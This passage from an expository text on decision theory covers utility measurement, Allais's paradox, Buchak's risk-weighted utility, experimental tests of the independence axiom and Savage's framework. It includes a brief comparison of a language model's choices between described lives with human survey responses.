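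Even where swaps work, the utilities they yield are unique up to the choice of zero and unit only once we have decided to represent strength of preference by differences. If differences in u represent a person's comparisons, then ratios of e^u represent them too, and e^u is not a positive affine transformation of u. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call such utilities "relatively cardinal". Lottery utilities are cardinal in the same way, once we have decided to represent a lottery by its average utility. A person could therefore have one cardinal utility function for swaps and another for gambles. Neither set of axioms guarantees that the two agree, so experiments must test whether they do.

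### Gambles and judgements compared

In the published version of *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) measured the utility of money both ways for the same people. They recruited 50 economics students in France and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The amounts were in French francs, at about six to the dollar.

The main gamble method begins with a gamble that pays 5,000 francs with probability 1/3 and 2,000 otherwise. The experimenters lowered the 2,000 to 1,000 and found the amount t₁ that had to replace the 5,000 to make the new gamble exactly as good. Under expected utility,

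⅓u(t₁) + ⅔u(1,000) = ⅓u(5,000) + ⅔u(2,000)

so u(t₁) − u(5,000) = 2[u(2,000) − u(1,000)]. They then started again from t₁ to find t₂, and continued up to t₆. The right-hand side is the same each time, so the amounts are equally spaced in utility.

The direct method used no gambles. The students named an amount s₂ that they preferred to t₁ exactly as strongly as they preferred t₁ to 5,000. They built the rest of the scale the same way. These are the average amounts.

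| Steps up the scale | From gambles (francs) | From direct judgements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

On both scales, a step of equal utility takes more money near the top than near the bottom. From the second step on, the direct amounts are all higher than those on the other scale, but none of the differences is statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211).

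The two methods might agree only because their questions feel alike. As a check, 34 of the students also stated the sure amount they found as good as a gamble between t₆ and 5,000 francs. When the chance of t₆ was 1/3, expected utility implies that this amount should equal t₂. The average was 10,011 francs, which was not significantly different from t₂. When the chance was 2/3, the amount should have equalled t₄, about 18,000 francs, but the average was only 13,329. Abdellaoui and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all four methods measured the same utility function (p = 0.001).

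Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, accounts for the mismatch. For gambles that give x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, the value is

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y)

where w turns each probability into a decision weight. Earlier experiments had put w(1/3) at about 1/3 and w(2/3) at about 0.51. With these weights, the sure amount in the last test should have a utility of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 14,500 francs. The observed 13,329 is not significantly different from that. The main gamble method needs no correction, because every step uses the same probability and so the same weights. After the correction, the four methods no longer differed significantly (p = 0.6).

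This is evidence that the two kinds of utility are close, at least on average and for money. Under expected utility, u reflects both diminishing value and dislike of risk, while under prospect theory, w accounts for part of the dislike of risk. The u estimated under prospect theory roughly matched the students' direct judgements, as it would if φ were close to a straight line.

But failing to find a difference among 47 people is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the averages at the top of the scale are more than 3,000 francs apart. The students' choices were hypothetical, their individual answers were too noisy to test, and the experimenters applied the same weights from other studies to everyone. The result also describes how people choose without showing how they should. Someone who thinks that a rational person gives a 2/3 chance a weight of exactly 2/3 can't use w to express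 a reasonable dislike of risk. She must either include that dislike in u, which then no longer measures strength of preference, or deny that the dislike is reasonable.

### Choosing between whole lives

How much income people would give up to live a year longer matters for health and environmental policy. Researchers usually estimate this from the extra pay people demand for taking very small risks of death, but many people find such small risks hard to evaluate. In *Living Large or Long*, Chandra et al. (2025) registered a survey that avoids these risks by asking people to choose between completed lives.

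*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey and compares its results with a language model's choices. The researchers wrote 28 template stories, each several paragraphs long. One is about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. They randomly drew each character's age at death, between 60 and 90, and household income, between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. Respondents read two stories and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The first wave included 3,050 respondents after exclusions, which were mostly for rushing. The first and second waves together collected 31,272 choices.

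Because income and age at death varied independently of the rest of each story, the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choices. In simplified form, they gave each life the score

b·ln(income) + c·ln(age at death) + the value of the rest of the story

A 1% longer life then makes up for an income about c/b per cent lower. If some people answer at random, b and c shrink in the same proportion, so c/b stays the same. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, measured a similar exchange rate in a survey of 20,000 people in seven countries. The median and mean answers implied that people would spend at most about two years in poverty to gain a year of life.

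These exchange rates are ordinal information, although they look cardinal. They show which combinations of income and years a person finds equally good, and any utility function that preserves her ranking gives the same rates. Suppose a respondent compares lives whose income and length are known for sure, and ranks them by income multiplied by age at death. Her choices fit the utility functions ln(income × age), income × age and (income × age)² equally well.

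Now suppose her income is fixed and she can choose between dying at 75 for certain and an even chance of dying at 60 or 90. With the logarithm, the gamble is as good as dying at about 73.5, so she takes the certainty. With the plain product, she is indifferent. With the square, the gamble is as good as dying at about 76.5, so she takes the gamble. Choices between certain lives therefore can't show how she feels about risking years. When a policy changes people's risk of an early death instead of giving each of them a known number of extra years, multiplying the expected number of extra years by the income people would give up for a guaranteed extra year assumes an attitude to risk that the survey didn't measure.

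Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the same pairs of stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before anyone had published the survey results. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and the model's was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. So the model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again weeks later, they chose the same story only 74% of the time.

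The exchange rates matched less closely. GPT-5.4's immediate answers gave longer life about 45% more value relative to income than people's answers did, a difference that could be due to chance. Its answers after reasoning gave longer life more than twice as much value as people's did, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning therefore improved the model's predictions of which life people would choose but worsened its estimate of how they trade years of life against income. The comparison covers only lives with certain outcomes, so models' choices among gambles need separate tests.

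### From populations to lotteries

A population can contain three people, even though one respondent can't live three lives at once. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use this in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (previously titled *Share the Sugar*) to argue that a ranking of whole populations can determine the ranking of lotteries over them.

The argument assumes that outcomes have a complete ranking and that betterness is transitive. It also assumes stochastic dominance and Personal Good, the principle that only each possible person's chances count. The remaining premise, Substitution, is that any sufficiently large group of possible people could make up a population exactly as good as a given one.

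Suppose we want to compare the certainty of population Z with a lottery that gives population X with probability 1/3 and population Y with probability 2/3. The construction has four steps.

1. Divide the possibilities into three equally likely states. The lottery gives X in one state and Y in the other two, while the sure option gives Z in all three.
2. In each state, replace the population with an equally good one, so that nobody who exists in one state of an option exists in another. This is possible by Substitution, and by stochastic dominance it doesn't change how good either option is.
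3. Move everyone into the first state. Each person still has a 1/3 chance of the same life, so by Personal Good both options are as good as before.
4. Both options now leave the other two states empty. By stochastic dominance, the better option is the one with the better population in the first state, and by transitivity the same is true of the original options.

We now compare two sure outcomes. One combines X with two populations as good as Y, and the other combines three populations as good as Z. For other probabilities, the number of states we use is the lowest common denominator of those probabilities.

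The construction turns probabilities into numbers of people. If someone ranks populations by total welfare, W, she must compare W(X) + 2W(Y) with 3W(Z). Dividing both by three gives the expected total welfare of each option. We can therefore conclude, without asking her about gambles, that she must be neutral about risks to total welfare and so φ must be a straight line.

This conclusion is strong enough to give us reason to question the premises, especially Personal Good, on which the argument relies most. According to step 3, a guarantee that Z will exist is no better than a 1/3 chance of a population three times the size and a 2/3 chance that nobody ever exists. Anyone who thinks an empty world would be bad beyond the loss to each possible person will reject this. Egalitarians may reject Personal Good too. Suppose a coin toss gives two people a welfare of 1 each on heads and 0 each on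 tails. A second toss gives one of them slightly more than 1 on heads and the other the same amount on tails, with 0 for whoever loses. Each person has a better prospect in the second toss, so it is better according to Personal Good, but only the first guarantees an equal result.

Substitution is hard to deny for anyone who accepts a complete ranking and thinks that it doesn't matter which people get which lives. But together with the other premises, it rules out ranking populations by average welfare, which makes one person at welfare 10 exactly as good as ten people at welfare 10. Suppose a coin toss gives one of these two populations on heads and one other person at welfare 2 on tails. By stochastic dominance, the toss is equally good whichever population we use. But if we move everyone to heads, the average there is 6 with the single person and about 9.3 with the ten, so the toss with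 the ten is better. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare must therefore give up one of the premises, and Personal Good is the obvious choice.

Stochastic dominance is less controversial here than elsewhere because this argument assumes that the person can compare every pair of outcomes. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend it against the principle that a person may decline to rank a gamble lower if it is certain not to give her an outcome she likes less. The two principles conflict only when she cannot compare some of the outcomes.

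Tarsney and colleagues argue for that assumption too. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if we slightly improve the artist's. Under the first option, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under the second, both people get the improved artist's life on heads, and both become bankers on tails. Each person's chances are better under the second option, so by Personal Good it is better overall. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. They conclude that anyone who thinks some lives are incomparable must give up either Personal Good or Negative Dominance.

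Such a defender has a reasonable case against Negative Dominance. She may think that lives are incomparable because it is indeterminate which is better. If we settled the matter in favour of the artist, the pair of improved artists would be better than a mixed pair, and if we settled it in favour of the banker, the pair of bankers would be. However we settled it, the second option would have an outcome better than those of the first, though no single outcome would be better under both settlements.

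Personal Good conflicts with stochastic dominance itself when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which every possible person, if she exists, has a 2/3 chance of a good life at +1 and a 1/3 chance of a bad one at −1. In the first state, one person exists and has a bad life. In each later state, everyone from the state before exists and has a good life, but a new group that outnumbers them by one has bad lives. Total welfare is −1 in every state. If we swap the good and bad lives, each person's chance of a good life falls to 1/3, but total welfare is now +1 in every state. Personal Good implies that the original lottery is better, even though its total is certain to be worse.

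## Allais's choices and the description of outcomes

The traveller's choices among gambles yielded a precise utility for the city only because they obeyed the independence axiom. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people, including people who know the axiom well, violate it. He meant them as an argument about how reasonable people choose, but economists later treated them mainly as an experiment on how people actually choose.

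Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters usually changed to 1 million and 5 million dollars. A person first chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01
- C: 1 million with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89
- D: 5 million with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90

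Many people choose A and D. With A they are sure of a fortune, and they see little point in risking it. They will probably get nothing from either C or D, so they choose the one with the larger prize.

### Why no utilities fit

Suppose someone who chooses A and D ranks gambles by expected utility. Her choice of A over B means that

u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.89·u(1m) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(1m) from both sides gives

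0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0)

Her choice of D over C means that

0.10·u(5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives

0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m)

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1, she chooses A only if u(1m) is above 10/11, and D only if it is below 10/11.

A dislike of risk can't explain her choices within expected utility theory. The theory represents that dislike only through the shape of her utility function, and the algebra shows that no utilities for the three sums of money can represent her ranking of the lotteries.

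Savage first chose A and D himself. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would settle each gamble.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, both gambles give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100. On the other eleven tickets, A gives the same prizes as C, and B gives the same prizes as D. Savage concluded that he should choose C if he chose A, and that he had corrected an error by changing his mind. Allais's defenders have looked for a relevant difference between the pairs, either in the outcomes or in how a person should combine them.

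### Describing "nothing" more finely

Someone who chooses A and D might say that the table leaves out part of what she cares about. If she took B and drew ticket 1, she would have given up a certain million and would blame herself for years. If she took D and got nothing, she could tell herself that she would probably have got nothing anyway. By Joyce's test for a complete description, "nothing, having passed up a sure million" and plain "nothing" are then different outcomes, because she strictly prefers the second.

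Write n* for the worse kind of nothing, and keep u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1. She still prefers D to C when u(1m) is below 10/11. But she now prefers A to B when

u(n*) < 11·u(1m) − 10

and both conditions can hold at once. If u(1m) is 0.9, the utility of n* has to be below −0.1. Her self-reproach then needs to be only about a tenth as bad as winning 5 million is good. If u(1m) is 0.5, the utility of n* has to be below −4.5, because the self-reproach has only a 1% chance of occurring and must outweigh a much larger advantage of B. So the finer description can accommodate anyone who chooses A and D, but it explains her choice naturally only if she values the first million almost as much as all five.

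If she will see the winning ticket, then taking D and drawing ticket 1 also means missing a million that C would have given her. If that disappointment is just as bad as missing the million in B, n* has probability 0.01 in both B and D, and the contradiction returns. Her defence therefore works only if passing up a certainty is especially bad, or if she never finds out what C would have paid.

In laboratory experiments, Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found that aversion to receiving nothing explained Allais's pattern better than attraction to certainty did. To produce the pattern, the aversion has to depend on the gamble as a whole, for instance on whether she could have avoided any chance of getting nothing. A low utility for "nothing" isn't enough, since the algebra holds however low u(0) is.

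### Machina's mother

The missing part of the description can sometimes be something other than a feeling. In a 1989 example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her daughter Abigail and her son Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but would rather toss a coin than do either.

If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", they have the same utility, and so does any lottery over them. Expected utility theory then implies that the mother should be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a child herself. She prefers the toss because it treats the children fairly, so she ranks "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" above "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her".

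Machina adds that Benjamin, after losing the toss, might ask for another one, since his mother prefers tossing a coin to just giving Abigail the treat. She can answer that he has already had his chance, which makes sense if the outcome includes how the child came to get the treat.

This description makes it harder to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including one that is certain to give "Abigail gets it after a fair toss". No such lottery can exist, because Benjamin might have won a fair toss. We can't find the utility of fairness with the indifference test unless the mother can compare prospects she could never face.

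### Limits on fine descriptions

If a person may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, expected utility theory fits any ranking of lotteries that we can represent by giving each lottery L a number V(L), with higher numbers for lotteries she prefers. We can describe each outcome as "this prize, received from lottery L" and let its utility be V(L). Every possible outcome of L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is also V(L). This works no matter how the original ranking violates independence. The defence of circular preferences raised the same difficulty.

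In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, the mother may distinguish a treat won in a fair toss from a treat given out of favouritism, because fairness is a good reason for a preference. Someone who gets the same million from ticket 7 or ticket 8 may not distinguish them unless she can give a reason to care about the number.

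Under Broome's rule, Allais's choices can't refute the independence axiom. If it is rational to care about having passed up a sure million, the outcomes differ and the choices obey the axiom. Otherwise, the choices break the axiom but are unreasonable.

On Broome's view, we must know which preferences are rational before we can apply the independence axiom. Many decision theorists hoped instead to use the axioms to determine which preferences are rational, while leaving people free to care about anything. If two observers disagree about whether self-reproach is a good reason for a preference, they will also disagree about whether the same person has broken the axiom, and no further choices of hers will settle the disagreement. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test the axiom, but a smaller one for someone who uses it to advise people, since an adviser must already judge what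 is worth caring about.

### Valuing chances themselves

Suppose the person who chose A and D does not fear self-reproach, and would choose the same way even if a pill made her forget the choice. She may simply value having been certain of the million. The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley defend the possibility of such preferences in *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015).

Stefánsson and Bradley extend Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank propositions, to propositions about chances, such as "Benjamin has a 50% chance of the treat". Orthodox theory assumes that once a person knows which prize she has received, she doesn't care what chance she had of receiving it. Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires this. In their theory, a gamble's value is still an average over the ways it might turn out, but each way includes the chances as well as the prize. This allows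 the mother to value each child's having a chance, and it allows someone who chooses A and D to care more about the difference between a 99% chance and certainty than about the difference between 10% and 11%.

The argument is more convincing for the mother than for Allais's choices. Having had a chance was good for Benjamin, even though he lost, because his mother treated him as Abigail's equal. It is harder to say why someone who took B and won 5 million should mind that she might have won nothing. And if chances may be valued in any way, the construction that fitted every ranking to expected utility works here too. So this view also needs an account of which attitudes to chances are reasonable.

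### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the prizes as they are and changes the rule for combining them. Expected utility multiplies each upward step in utility by the chance of getting at least that far. Buchak passes each of those chances through a function r before multiplying:

REU(P) = u(o₁) + Σ [u(oₖ) − u(oₖ₋₁)]·r(P(oₖ or better))

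The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a person weights an uncertain improvement by less than its probability, and so dislikes risk. Economists had used formulas of this kind to describe people's choices since the early 1980s. Buchak claims that choosing by such a formula can be rational.

Let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p².

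| Gamble | Chance of at least 1 million | Chance of 5 million | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

Risk-weighted utility is higher for A and D, while expected utility with the same numbers is higher for B and D. In each pair, the riskier gamble has a one-percentage-point lower chance of paying at least a million, but a 10% chance of paying 5 million. That 10% chance gets a weight of 0.01 in both pairs. But going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight on getting at least a million by 0.0199, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021. With the same r, u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1, this pattern of preferences appears whenever u(1m) is between about 0.33 and 0.83.

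Buchak's rule also separates utility from attitude to risk, which the indifference test combined. A traveller with u(city) = 0.64 and r(p) = p² finds the city exactly as good as an 80% chance of the beach with home as the alternative, because 0.8² = 0.64. So does an expected utility maximiser with u(city) = 0.8. But the expected utility maximiser finds a coin toss between the beach and the city as good as a 90% chance of the beach with home as the alternative, while the other traveller finds it only as good as an 85% chance. We can therefore use choices among gambles to distinguish a curved utility function from a risk function, provided that some of the gambles offer something other than a single prize or home.

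The rule can't explain why Machina's mother prefers the coin toss. The two outcomes are equally good to her, so the difference in value between them is zero, and no r can make the toss better than either. To explain her preference, we have to describe the outcomes more finely or assign value to the chances themselves.

The main objection to Buchak is that tickets 12 to 100 seem irrelevant, and that a person who lets them matter will have preferences that conflict over time. Suppose she will receive 1 million if she draws one of those tickets. If she draws any of the other eleven, she may choose between 1 million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Before the draw, she prefers planning to take the million, which amounts to A, to planning to gamble, which amounts to B. But once she learns that she has one of the eleven tickets, the million is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)²,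 or about 1.65, so she carries out the plan she liked less. She would have paid a little beforehand to remove the choice, which seems odd when nobody would force her to gamble.

Buchak answers that the guarantee in A is a feature of the whole gamble, not of any single ticket. Someone who compares gambles ticket by ticket has already assumed that such features can't matter. When choices are made over time, the person can foresee what she will do after the draw and plan around it. Buchak accepts that this may mean turning down options or free information, and argues that doing so can be rational for someone who cares about risk. Her position is coherent, but her opponents can fairly point out that an expected utility maximiser never has to give anything up to restrain her later self in such cases.

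The construction that fits any ranking to expected utility also lets us redescribe the outcomes so that Buchak's chooser maximises it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended the orthodox theory against Buchak along these lines. We couldn't tell from anyone's choices which account is right, since the two differ over whether an attitude to risk belongs in the value of an outcome.

### How often people choose Allais's pattern

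Experiments can show how many people choose A and D, and under what conditions. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) report in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* that 38 of those experiments showed Allais's pattern and 27 showed no paradox. In the other 16, people who broke the axiom mostly chose B and C.

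The size of the prizes affects how many people choose A and D. In a Dutch study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 34% of 401 people chose A and D when the prizes were hypothetical millions. When the top prize was about 28 dollars, 15% did so for hypothetical money and 19% for real money. This decline is not evidence against Buchak's rule, because utility is roughly proportional to money for small sums, so the smaller prize has about a fifth of the utility of the larger one. With r(p) = p², a person then chooses B and D, as expected utility theory also recommends.

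People's choices also depend on how experimenters present the gambles. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, 44% of the 236 people who saw the gambles in their usual form chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C. Another 212 people saw the same gambles broken into stages, which makes the shared part easier to notice. Of these, 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. Savage would have expected the decline. But someone who cares about certainty could object that breaking the gambles into stages also makes it harder to see that A guarantees a million.

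The reversed pattern is harder to explain with Buchak's rule. It tends to appear when the riskier gamble in the first pair has equal or nearly equal chances of giving the top prize and giving nothing, instead of Allais's 10% and 1%. In a 1992 experiment by Chris Starmer with chances of 10% each, 27% of 124 people chose B and C, and 9% chose A and D. No function that gets steeper as p rises, as p² does, can produce the choice of B and C. With such a function, losing a 10% chance of a prize lowers a gamble's value more when the prize was certain than when the chance was small to begin with, so anyone who prefers C to D must also prefer A to B.

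McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested how far the reversal extends by asking 2,102 people online to value gambles under 20 combinations of probabilities. People showed Allais's pattern when the probabilities were close to his, but a pronounced reverse pattern across much of the range. They also tended to prefer a mixture of a sure sum and a gamble to either one alone. One such mixture gave a 90% chance of 27 dollars and a 9% chance of 35 dollars. This resembles the mother's preference for tossing a coin, but fairness can't explain it because only one person receives the money.

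None of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory, under their usual assumptions, fits this combination of results. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest that people trade off their total chance of winning something against how much they expect to win. Individuals varied a great deal, and the most common combination of attitudes accounted for only 15% of observations. Allais's original choices therefore seem a poor guide to a general attitude to risk, although they still refute expected utility over money as a description of the many people who make them.

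### Preference or noise

Some apparent violations may be slips. The clearest evidence concerns another of Allais's examples, the *common-ratio effect*. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people tend to choose 3,000 dollars for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing each chance of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair. With u(0) = 0, expected utility theory recommends the 3,000 in both pairs if u(3,000) is more than 0.8 times u(4,000), and the 4,000 in both if it is less. Under Buchak's rule, the risk function r(p) = p² doesn't explain the switch, because it changes this threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 in both pairs. Explaining the switch would require a risk function of a different shape.

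But dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so people may make more mistakes in the second pair. Under a standard model of errors, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time in the first pair will pick it only 56% of the time in the second. This drop of 17 percentage points would occur even though the person's underlying preferences obey the independence axiom.

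*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by asking people for amounts instead of choices. Participants were asked what sure sum was as good as a gamble, and then what sum was as good when all the chances were reduced by the same proportion. Someone who follows expected utility theory should name the same sum both times. The answers of 900 people online showed no systematic tendency toward the common-ratio effect. When the same people made ordinary choices, noise could produce the effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

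Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. Under the same model of errors, the average sums that an expected utility maximiser names can differ between the two questions unless she is risk-neutral. They also question this model. If a person's utilities for money vary from moment to moment, but each choice maximises expected utility given her utilities at the time, scaling down the chances doesn't change how often she picks each option.

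They recommend counting the common-ratio effect only when the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, because errors that are equally likely in either direction can bring a majority closer to half but can't reverse it. By this stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show the reverse. Blavatskyy and colleagues had compared how many people broke the axiom in each direction, and found the effect in 59% of the same experiments and the reverse in 10%. Noise may therefore account for part of the original evidence, but probably not all of it. In the 2024 study's choice data, however, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases under the stricter test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute this to the wider range of gambles in that study. This explanation fits the finding that people's violations change direction as the probabilities change.

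### Whether people stand by their choices

Savage treated his own violation as an error once he had seen the tickets. If most people did the same, the axiom would remain a good standard for their choices even though they often break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw rules, including the independence axiom, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. They could let a rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves. They then chose between actual lotteries. If they had broken a rule they had endorsed, they could revise their decision about the rule, their lottery choices or both. All of these decisions could affect their pay.

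83% of participants let the independence axiom choose for them, compared with 14% who did so for a rule that prescribed the opposite. Yet three quarters of those who endorsed the axiom then broke it. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 34% of the 96 violations, gave up the axiom in 16%, and left the conflict in place in 47%. The headline result, that people corrected their choices in 47% of violations, covers independence and five other axioms together, some of which are much easier to follow.

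A second experiment, with 500 people online, weakens the case further. People who had endorsed independence and then broken it changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of cases, but people who had endorsed the opposite rule also changed theirs to fit that rule in 31% of cases. At least online, some of the revisions may therefore reflect a general readiness to follow a rule once an experimenter points out a conflict with it.

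Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and found no evidence that people regard their violations of independence as mistakes. They did find such evidence for transitivity and for the rule that a person's favourite of three options should remain the favourite when one of the others is removed. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, leaving a choice that conflicts with an axiom unchanged doesn't show that a person has considered the axiom and rejected it.

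Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, looked for deliberate rejection more directly. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and let all 237 participants in Bonn reconsider their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. One of their four axioms, branch independence, requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when a prize that both give with the same probability is replaced by another, as happens on tickets 12 to 100 between Allais's two pairs. Only 40% of participants let this axiom choose for them.

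Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and finally declined to endorse it, and as a mistake if she endorsed it and changed her choices to fit. Across the four axioms, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence. But the researchers had picked lotteries in which avoiding regret gave people a reason to break the axioms. Their results show that many people will stand by a violation when they see a reason for it, but not how often people have such a reason in ordinary choices.

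## Savage's omelette and the probabilities behind an act

Everyone knows the odds in Allais's choices, but Savage wanted a theory for people who have to supply the odds themselves. His account opens with the example of a cook who takes over making an omelette from someone who has just broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and will go to waste if it isn't used in the omelette. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The numbers in brackets are utilities she might have.

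| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Suppose she thinks the egg has a 90% chance of being good. Breaking it into the bowl then gives her a 90% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 10% chance of no omelette. Using the saucer gives her a 90% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 10% chance of a five-egg one, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing the egg away gives her a five-egg omelette for certain, with a 90% chance that she has wasted a good egg.

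If p is the probability that the egg is good, the expected utilities are 10p for the bowl, 7 + 2p for the saucer and 8 − p for throwing it away. She should throw the egg away if p is below 1/3, use the saucer if p is between 1/3 and 7/8, and use the bowl if p is above 7/8. At p = 0.9, the bowl has an expected utility of 9, compared with 8.8 for the saucer.

This calculation uses the same p for all three acts, which is reasonable because nothing she does with the egg affects whether it is already rotten. In other choices, the act can affect the probabilities. Bradley notes in *Decision Problems* that people who insure their houses against fire may become less careful, which would make a fire more likely.

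### From preferences to probabilities

The cook's 90% may come from long experience with eggs. Savage wanted to define such probabilities by what a person would choose, but her willingness to bet on an event depends both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much she wants the prize. He separated the two by placing conditions on her ranking of acts.

Savage's first postulate is that the ranking is complete and transitive. The second comes from what he called the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman deciding whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. The postulate is the counterpart for acts of the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, as Allais's paired gambles do on tickets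 12 to 100, replacing those outcomes with other shared outcomes must not change the preference between the acts. Many people break this condition in Allais's choices, and also when they don't know the odds.

Savage used a bet to find out which of two events a person thinks more likely. Suppose someone has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and we promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good. Another postulate requires that the size of the prize not affect his choice, so he must still pick the brown egg if we offer a penny instead of a dollar.

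These comparisons behave somewhat like comparisons between numbers. Let D be an event that can't happen together with B or with C. By the sure-thing principle, adding the same prize for D to a bet on B and a bet on C doesn't affect which one someone prefers. So B is more likely than C exactly when "B or D" is more likely than "C or D", just as adding the same amount to two numbers keeps them in order.

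A coin can supply the numbers. Suppose that the cook regards all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on the egg than on any 921 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 922 than on the egg, her probability for a good egg lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, very close to 0.9. More tosses would narrow the range. Rather than assume a fair coin, Savage assumed that whenever a person thinks C more likely than B, she can divide the states into events so small that C remains more likely even if we add any one of them to B. From this and his other postulates, he proved that exactly one probability function matches all her comparisons.

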